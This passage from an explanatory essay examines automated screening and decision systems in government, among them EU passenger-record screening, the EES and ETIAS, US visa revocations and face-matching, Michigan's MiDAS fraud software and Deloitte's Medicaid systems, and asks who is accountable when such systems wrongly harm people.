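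The expansion has been in effect since 17 July 2026, when the appeal court suspended all of Cobb's order, as AILA's *D.C. Circuit Allows Expansion of Expedited Removal* (2026) reports. On 30 November the full court declined to rehear the case, which now returns to Cobb. Four judges explained that the late disclosures had changed the case's factual basis and that she remains free to apply the law to the new facts, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Make the Road NY v. Huffman*. The June ruling decided only that the challengers were unlikely to win on the earlier record.

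Other cases test how far the border rules extend. In *Barbosa da Cunha v. Freden* (2026), the government argued that a law on people seeking admission requires it to detain long-settled residents without a bond hearing. The Second Circuit ruled against the government and in September declined to rehear the case. The Supreme Court has agreed to review whether a presidential proclamation allows officials to quickly deport people arriving at the border and block them from seeking asylum, according to Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border*.

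### Five wrong flags in six

In the European Union, software screens air passengers before they land. Airlines send their booking records, known as passenger name records, to each country's passenger information unit. These records can include contact and payment details, luggage and travel companions. The software compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals.

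Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the system. In its 2022 judgment (C-817/19), the Court of Justice noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 were found to be false positives on individual review. According to a European Commission review, the software flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019. That is 5,900 flags per million passengers, of which at least about 4,900 would be wrong if the same share were false positives.

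These figures look terrible for the software but fairly good for the reviewers, who found its mistakes. If the reviewers had discarded only 5% of the flags, as HMRC's staff did before stopping Child Benefit, they would have passed on 950 of the 1,000 travellers to the authorities, including at least 783 who were wrongly flagged. The error rate includes only the mistakes that reviewers recognised, so some of the other 167 travellers may also have been harmless. The figures also do not show how many dangerous passengers the software missed.

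The Court allowed the screening to continue under strict conditions. Staff must review each hit individually, by non-automated means, and find grounds for reasonable suspicion before the unit passes it on. Each country must give its reviewers clear and precise criteria, so that any two of them would treat the same hit alike, and must keep records that allow their work to be checked. If a reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. They may not base a decision that seriously harms a passenger on the automated result alone.

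Several of these rules address discrimination. The screening criteria must take account of evidence both for and against suspicion, and they must not put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* notes that the Court saw risks of discrimination in both the automated processing and the manual review. Requiring criteria for the manual review is sensible because a reviewer told only to use judgment could clear business travellers but refer students with the same itinerary for further action.

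The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process or its criteria without human intervention. It was concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make it hard for a reviewer to assess the hit or for the passenger to challenge it. Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data* reads the judgment as banning "black box" machine learning altogether. It is less clear whether a country could use a model that learned from past cases but no longer changes. Such a model does not rewrite its own criteria, but the Court's objection would still apply if staff could not explain a hit.

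The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) also bars countries from processing the records of flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. After six months, countries generally may not keep the records of passengers who raise no suspicion.

Airlines send the records 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed, so a unit often has hours to look at a hit before the traveller reaches passport control. This weakens any objection from an airport that reviewing every hit takes too long. An officer who first sees the alert at the desk has a much better excuse for acting on it without checking.

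### An exit that nobody recorded

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces the passport stamps of short-stay visitors with an electronic record of each entry and exit, together with a facial image and usually fingerprints. Countries began introducing it on 12 October 2025, and it was due to cover all external border crossings by 10 April 2026. Visitors may generally stay for up to 90 days in any 180-day period. The system counts the days and automatically lists anyone who has passed the limit without a recorded exit.

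In a hypothetical case, a Brazilian engineer named Ana visits Lisbon from 1 to 10 March. The border guard records her arrival, but nobody records her departure, so the system still counts her as present. Her 90th day would be 29 May, so on 30 May the system lists her as an overstayer, although she has been at home in São Paulo for months.

HMRC made the same mistake about Nora Byrne, whose file had no record of her return. The problem is easiest to imagine where a border post suspends the system to shorten its queues. In December 2025 an association of European airports reported that the checks had increased waiting times to as much as three hours, and Portugal then suspended the system at Lisbon airport. Those reports concerned queues, not false overstays, but a visitor who is registered on arrival and leaves during a suspension could end up in Ana's position. Guards continued to stamp passports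 during the introductory period, which gave travellers some backup evidence.

Under EU border rules, officials may presume that a visitor with no exit record has overstayed. The visitor can rebut the presumption with credible evidence, such as a ticket or proof of having been elsewhere. Ana can fairly easily produce a Brazilian payslip or a card payment, but she may not know she needs one until she lands in Madrid a year later, since the missing exit causes no trouble while she is at home. The system keeps a record without an exit for five years and a complete one for three. Asking the airline for its boarding list when the 90 days run out would be more useful, because the evidence is still easy to find then.

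### Software that may approve but not refuse

Ana's missing exit could also affect her next application to travel. Visitors who do not need a visa will have to apply online to the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) before they leave home. After several delays, the EU announced that ETIAS would start in the last quarter of 2026, so there is no useful record yet of how often its flags are wrong. During a transitional period of at least six months after the launch, border guards should not turn people away merely for lacking an authorisation.

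The software compares an application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, including the list of overstayers, and with a watchlist. It also applies screening rules based on characteristics such as age range, nationality, city of residence and occupation. If it finds nothing, it issues the authorisation. Otherwise, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, has up to 12 hours to check whether the hit matches the application. Confirmed hits go to officials in a member state, who approve or refuse the application.

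Those officials may not refuse an application automatically because it matched a risk indicator. They must assess each applicant individually and give reasons for any refusal, and the applicant can appeal. But an applicant who does not reply in time to a request for more information is refused, whatever the reason.

Canada has used a similar arrangement for some visitor visas since 2018. A program can find that an applicant qualifies, but only an officer can refuse an application, and an officer also makes the separate security decision.

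The case for automating only approvals starts with who is harmed by a mistake. If software wrongly approves Ana, the state can still stop her at the border, but a wrong refusal means she loses the trip and may have to declare the refusal on later applications. Automating routine approvals also gives officials more time for difficult cases. People who are approved have little need for a hearing, so it matters less that no human gave them one.

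The objection is that officials then see only the people whom the software would not approve. Suppose 100,000 people apply and there is good reason to refuse 100 of them. The software approves 95,000 immediately, close to the share the European Commission originally expected for ETIAS, and sends the other 5,000 to officials, including 80 of the 100. Only 1.6% of the people in this queue should be refused, but an official who never sees an ordinary application may assume that everyone in it is there for a good reason. The British visa streaming tool led to the same worry. If the officials refuse 500 people, at least 420 of those refusals are wrong.

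The delay from being sent to the queue can also do harm. An applicant who waits two weeks for a decision may miss a funeral, even if an official then approves the trip. If the screening rules send 10% of applicants from one country to the queue and 2% from another, people from the first country will be delayed five times as often, and a table of final refusals will not show this difference.

Mixing unlabelled ordinary applications into the queue, as an agency could do with flagged benefit files, would weaken the suspicion. But adding 5,000 of them would double the work and reveal little about wrongful approvals. The software wrongly approved 20 people among 95,000, so a random 5,000 would contain about one. Telling officials the 1.6% figure would take much less work, though experiments on automation bias don't show that it would be enough.

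On balance, the arrangement seems better than letting software refuse people, provided that the queue moves quickly and officials have information beyond the hit. That information is harder to get for a screening rule than for a database match. An official can check whether Ana overstayed, but may have nothing to check if the rule flagged her for resembling people who did.

### Screening people who already have visas

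Since 2025, the United States has largely done the opposite, using searches to find people who should lose permission they already have. The State Department said in August 2025 that it was continuously reviewing more than 55 million people with valid visas. In January 2026, it announced that it had revoked more than 100,000 visas since President Trump returned to office.

If the review wrongly flagged only one visa holder in 1,000, it would produce about 55,000 mistaken flags, more than half the number of announced revocations. The announcement does not include how many revocations began with an automated search or how many flags officials rejected, so nobody can calculate the real error rate from it.

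By law, only an official can revoke a visa, so the government can say that a person made each decision. But the State Department's manual allows a "prudential" revocation on suspicion alone that someone no longer qualifies. The official may then need to confirm only that there is a suspicion, which a flag supplies. HMRC's rule on suspending payments had the same weakness. Suspicion can quickly lead to action, as it did when police matches ended thousands of student records.

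Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". In a lawsuit brought by university teachers that year, an immigration intelligence official testified that his analysts had received more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 of these people.

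The reviewers set aside at least 96% of the names, which suggests that they examined them. But in September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. Careful review offers little protection when the reviewers apply an unlawful criterion.

### A face match on the street

Immigration officers now also run this kind of check far from any border. Since 2025 they have used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government records for a match. Illinois and Chicago, which sued over the app in January 2026, say officers have used it for more than 100,000 scans in the field.

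DHS said in response to the lawsuit that the app had a deliberately high threshold for declaring a match and searched only limited immigration data. A high threshold reduces false matches, but a larger database makes them more likely. News reports put the number of images available to the app at about 200 million. Suppose a stranger's face has a one in ten billion chance of wrongly matching any one image, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match in the database is then about 2%. If the chance per image is one in a billion, it is about 18%.

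The department's 2023 policy barred officers from using a face match as the sole basis for enforcement action. But in October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it. If his account is accurate, the agency was telling its officers to trust a match over contrary evidence, which is a commission error.

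In an Oregon case, an officer testified that agents had scanned a detained woman's face twice and received two different names. 404 Media, which reported the testimony in January 2026, wrote that both names were wrong. The second scan exposed the problem, but an officer who had stopped after the first would have had no sign that the name was wrong.

A search that finds nobody is also easy to misread. The person may have entered unlawfully, they may be an American citizen who has never applied for a passport, or the photograph may have been bad. Under the expanded rules on expedited removal, an officer who assumes unlawful entry can begin a process that removes the person without a hearing before a judge. The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match, but it has an exception for borders and would not cover a search that found no match. In the United States, an officer could at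 least compare fingerprints or call the office that issued the birth certificate before taking anyone into custody.

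## Who answers for a wrongful action

Suppose the officer calls nobody, and an American citizen spends two days in a cell because the app returned a stranger's name. She may want someone to explain how it happened, correct the record, compensate her and punish whoever was at fault. Getting one of these kinds of accountability does not guarantee the others. HMRC, for example, corrected thousands of Child Benefit suspensions but had compensated only 51 people by April 2026.

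The knowledge needed to explain a wrongful action is usually spread across several people and organisations. The official who suspended Nora Byrne's payment could say what was on the screen, but only managers could say why HMRC had dropped the payroll check, and the Home Office knew best what its travel records left out. If the flag is a score, the software company may be the only one able to explain it. A minister seldom knows any of this first-hand, but can order officials to find out and has to answer to Parliament.

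Correcting a mistake requires access to whatever needs changing. The official can restore Nora's payment but cannot fill the gap in the travel data, and a supplier that finds a faulty rule may need the agency's permission to change it. Compensation nearly always comes from the agency or the supplier because they have the money. Punishment is fair only for someone who could have acted differently. A fine on a public agency mostly costs taxpayers, including the people it wronged, while a dismissal, a cancelled contract or a lost election more directly affects those who made the choices.

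Punishing those responsible can conflict with finding out what happened, because people who fear punishment have a reason to explain as little as possible. Some public inquiries therefore compel witnesses to answer but stop prosecutors from using the answers against them.

### The moral crumple zone

The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control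 to them at a very difficult moment.

A border officer might detain a harmless traveller whom a watchlist flagged because a clerk had mistyped a passport number. The officer could not see the original record, so blaming her would fit Elish's description of people who are blamed for failures they had little control over. But her managers have little reason to blame her, since that would draw attention to the list. They will more likely call it a system error and blame nobody.

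Suppose a border officer interviews a traveller flagged by a watchlist, finds nothing suspicious and lets him in. A month later the man carries out an attack, and the newspapers report that an officer ignored a warning. The officer will probably take most of the blame, even if his decision was reasonable because the list had been wrong about everyone else he had stopped that year.

Elish's idea therefore fits the officer who overrides a flag better than the one who follows it. It can still apply to Priya if the agency needs someone to blame, because it can say that its staff always have the final decision. But not every officer who makes a mistake is a moral crumple zone. An officer who is handed a genuine birth certificate, has time to check it and trusts the app anyway is at fault, even if a manager who told staff to treat matches as definitive is more at fault.

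Unequal blame gives officers a reason to agree with the computer. Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous traveller would do 50 times as much damage to Owen's career as wrongly detaining a harmless one. If he considers only his career, he should detain whenever

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 1

where p is the chance that the flag is right. That is true whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. Owen could be 97% sure that a traveller is harmless and still protect himself by detaining him.

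It is reasonable for officers to give somewhat more weight to avoiding a wrongful clearance than a wrongful detention, since an attack does far more harm than a missed connection. But the weights should reflect harm to the public rather than to the officer's career. An agency could bring officers' incentives closer to the public interest by judging officers on the evidence they had when they decided, and by looking for wrongful detentions as actively as wrongful clearances.

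### How Michigan's software found fraud

When Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused someone of fraud, there was often no officer to blame. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS that could issue a fraud accusation, decide the case and collect the money without an employee reviewing it. A dissenting judge described this process in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a 2023 federal appeal ruling.

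An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS compared someone's benefits with their wages. Like Robodebt, it averaged earnings, so someone who claimed benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March appeared to have earned $100 in every week of January.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not mention fraud. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Denying the false information had no effect. The second question offered eight answers, such as "I needed the money", but none let the person say that they had met the conditions. MiDAS found fraud if the person chose one of three answers, including needing the money, or did not reply within ten days. Four other answers led to a demand for repayment without a finding of fraud, and only "Other" took the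 case out of the automated process.

Federal investigators later found that most of the fraud findings resulted from claimants not replying to letters. Not replying was weak evidence of fraud, because MiDAS searched six years of claims and sent the letters to whatever address it had. Thousands came back undelivered, and nobody followed them up.

The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest of 1% a month. In the dissent's example, someone who had received $400 four years earlier would owe $3,232. Most states charged a penalty of 10% to 15%, according to testimony from Stephen Geskey, the agency's head of policy. At 15%, the penalty on $400 would have been $60 instead of $1,600. If people did not pay, MiDAS began taking their tax refunds and part of their wages. Patti Cahoo learned the state wanted $34,475 when she checked her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy.

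### How many of the findings were wrong

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93%, but sources differ on where it came from. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) attributes it to an initial state review of more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. According to the dissent, the state's Auditor General selected 22,427 automatic findings for review, and 93% of those involved no fraud. The dissent adds that others have since questioned the number.

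If the smaller review was right, about 20,900 findings were wrong. By the state's own evidence, MiDAS played some part in 67,740 fraud decisions, so the overall error rate would be at least 31%. The claimants argued that at least half of the decisions were wrong. *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter on automated government, gives a total of more than 40,000 false accusations, which would be about 59% of the decisions.

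Some people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. They should have had to return only the overpayment, not five times as much.

The Auditor General also found that more than 90% of calls to the number printed on the fraud letters went unanswered. In August 2015 the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the automatic fraud decisions switched off after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. A federal official told her the following month that an automated system may not make such decisions. She replied that her staff had found no rule against it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. In November the U.S. Department of Labor reported that the agency had violated federal law in six ways.

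A union, a legal centre and several accused people had already sued. According to the Associated Press' *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017), they did not ask for damages, and the settlement made permanent the changes the agency had introduced after August 2015. The case helped correct the system but did not compensate the people the system had harmed.

### Damages from the state

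Grant Bauserman had received unemployment benefits for about six months when the agency accused him of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He appealed in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits, and it then returned his money.

Bauserman's lawsuit continued as a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. An appeal against a benefits decision could show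 that Bauserman had committed no fraud, but it would not compensate him for how the state had treated him.

The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is only a hope. Justice Viviano, dissenting, answered that courts can order a government to stop violating the constitution, but only the legislature may decide when the government must pay damages. His objection has some force, because damages come out of a public budget that elected politicians control. But the legislature's responsibility for that budget also gives it a reason to delay creating a remedy.

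The 4–3 decision allowed about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge approved it in January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), an average of about $6,700 each before legal costs. A lawyer for the claimants told Bridge Michigan that everyone in the group would receive more than they had lost, but the group was less than a tenth of the 40,000. One reason may be that people had to give notice of a claim within six months of losing their money. Karl Williams, one of the three original claimants, lost his case because he missed this deadline.

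### Officials and suppliers in court

In 2017, Cahoo and others sued nineteen of the agency's staff and three contractors in federal court. One of the staff, Debra Singleton, ran the department that collected overpayments. She testified that she played no part in deciding who had committed fraud and had no power to stop collections. In 2021, Judge David Lawson dismissed the claims against her and two other managers because the evidence did not show that they had approved or knowingly accepted the unlawful policies. This was the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the judge released those closest to the collections and kept Moffett-Massey and Geskey in the case.

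Responsibility was also hard to establish at their level. One team wrote the forms, the legal department reviewed them, Geskey saw them next and the director gave final approval. The team's head could not recall anyone discussing whether the forms gave people a fair chance to respond. Geskey said he had advised against the automatic fraud findings, but he later drafted the agency's letter defending them. Moffett-Massey's name appeared on the forms, but she became director six months after MiDAS began running.

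A jury never decided between these accounts. In June 2023 the appeal court ruled two to one that both officials had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The four remaining claimants had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them. The state took their money or refused them new benefits months or years later, after sending notices that explained how to appeal. The majority knew of no earlier case from which the officials could have learned that this was unconstitutional. The dissenting judge thought the fraud finding itself had deprived the claimants of property, and the questionnaire was not fair warning.

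Immunity has a sensible purpose, since officials who risk bankruptcy over an unsettled legal question may be afraid to decide anything. But the majority did not rule on whether the forms were constitutional, so officials in another state that uses similar forms can say the law is still unclear. The judges did criticise MiDAS, writing that it made no sense to let a computer program decide whether somebody intended to commit fraud.

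The claims against two suppliers survived longer. FAST Enterprises built the system, and CSG Government Solutions advised the state and drafted its requirements. These required the system, among other things, to decide cases without staff and to issue decisions when people did not reply. CSG also recommended a clearer questionnaire that mentioned fraud, but the agency did not adopt it. Both companies argued that the agency was responsible because it had the final say.

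Lawson held that a supplier can share liability if the harm was a foreseeable result of its work, and left the disputed facts for a trial. He rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, because Michigan law already required designated representatives to examine claims. In an earlier appeal, the court had remarked that "MiDAS did not create itself" in response to an attempt to blame the software.

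The four claimants dropped the case before the trial, in January 2024, in return for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The settlement averaged $45,000 each before legal costs and left open whether the suppliers had violated anyone's rights.

### Deloitte's Medicaid systems

States and suppliers also disagree about who is responsible for errors in Medicaid, which covers disabled people and people on low incomes. At least 25 states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run the software that determines who qualifies. In *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, Pradhan and Liss (2024) valued these contracts at $5 billion or more and found that the systems had produced incorrect notices and sent paperwork to wrong addresses.

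In July 2026, KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* described Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis and takes eight medicines a day. Michigan refused her coverage in September 2025, saying she was not disabled and earned too much. Her lawyer believes the software failed to register her disability, although the state already had the evidence, and so counted all of her earnings instead of half. She paid for her medicines herself until the state approved her in January.

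Deloitte said that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities", and that states own the systems and set their specifications. Michigan's health department said it knew of no such widespread problem. In 2024, however, mental health providers had warned the department that some disabled people were being moved automatically into a plan that covered only family planning. The department denied the problem until reporters showed it the warning. It then acknowledged that it had asked Deloitte for a change, which took effect in January 2025, but said the purpose was "not to correct system errors".

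In Texas, Lilly Livingston, who has Down syndrome, was also enrolled in a limited women's health programme. The state admitted the enrolment was wrong but said her Medicaid coverage had never lapsed, which her lawyer disputes.

These cases do not show how often the systems make mistakes, because reporters and lawyers hear mainly from people who have had trouble. The court evidence is stronger. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee, which uses a Deloitte system, had violated federal law and the Constitution in its treatment of Medicaid recipients. At a trial in Florida that year, a Deloitte director testified that a "defect" might have caused new mothers to lose their coverage, according to Route Fifty's *Florida’s Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid* (2024). The claimants alleged that Florida had failed to explain its decisions and their right to appeal,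 which the state denied. Deloitte was not a defendant in either case.

Suing only the state is simpler for patients, who do not have to find out whether a programmer or a policy official made the mistake. The state can then try to recover the cost from its supplier, but it may have little reason to, because the federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing these systems and 75% of running them. A fault that blocked online applications in Kentucky cost $522,455, according to KFF Health News. If the 75% share applied, Kentucky paid only about $131,000 of that.

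A state may also depend on its supplier to correct errors. In 2010 Michigan's auditor found that the state could not run its benefits system independently, because the contractor had not passed on the necessary skills. Michigan says it now can. A better contract would require the supplier to correct its own errors without charge, keep records of how the software reached each decision, and provide witnesses when someone sues the state.

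### Why many people never get their day in court

An agency can sometimes end a lawsuit by giving back what it took and arguing that nothing remains to decide. Most judges in the student visa cases rejected this argument, but it has a reasonable basis, because courts should encourage agencies to fix mistakes quickly. Claims for damages are harder to end this way, because a refund does not compensate a person for harm suffered while the money was gone. Michigan's highest court let Bauserman seek compensation even though the state had returned his money years earlier.

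Many losses are also too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a British family £120 in bank charges, and a lawyer would charge £3,000. No sensible family would sue, even if 14,400 families lost more than £1.7 million in total. A class action solves this by letting all the families share the same lawyers, but England has only limited versions of it outside competition law.

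American courts do not always allow class actions, and the judge in *Cahoo* refused one. When Suzette Heathcote, another woman accused of fraud, later asked to join the case and represent the group, the court held that she had waited too long. Her lawyer had known of her claim for years but had chosen to let others pursue it.

### Auditors, ombudsmen and inquiries

An auditor can investigate without waiting for a claimant who can afford a lawyer. The auditors in Michigan and Britain could open the agencies' files and compare thousands of cases, which let them explain mistakes that no single family could have seen. But auditors generally report after the harm has happened, and they cannot order an agency to compensate anyone.

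An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies free of charge, which suits people with small losses, but can usually only recommend remedies, not order them. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority for stopping the childcare benefits of more than 200 families and recommended compensation. The scandal grew for more than three years before the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

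A public inquiry can compel witnesses and documents, and the Robodebt inquiry used that power to uncover the evidence that led to a second settlement. Inquiries are expensive, so governments reserve them for failures that are already notorious. Their findings can also lead to punishment, whereas the Michigan lawsuits led to almost none. None of those lawsuits ended with a judgment against a named official or supplier, and Rick Snyder, the governor when MiDAS was running, had left office long before the state agreed to pay damages.

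*Technology and Public Law* observes that responsible individuals are hard to identify after such failures because so many people help buy, design and approve a system. An agency could make this easier by naming one senior official who must approve any change to the checks between a flag and an action. HMRC had no such official when it dropped the payroll check. The official would also need the power to stop the system. Otherwise, the agency would only have shifted the blame to a more senior person who could not prevent the failure.
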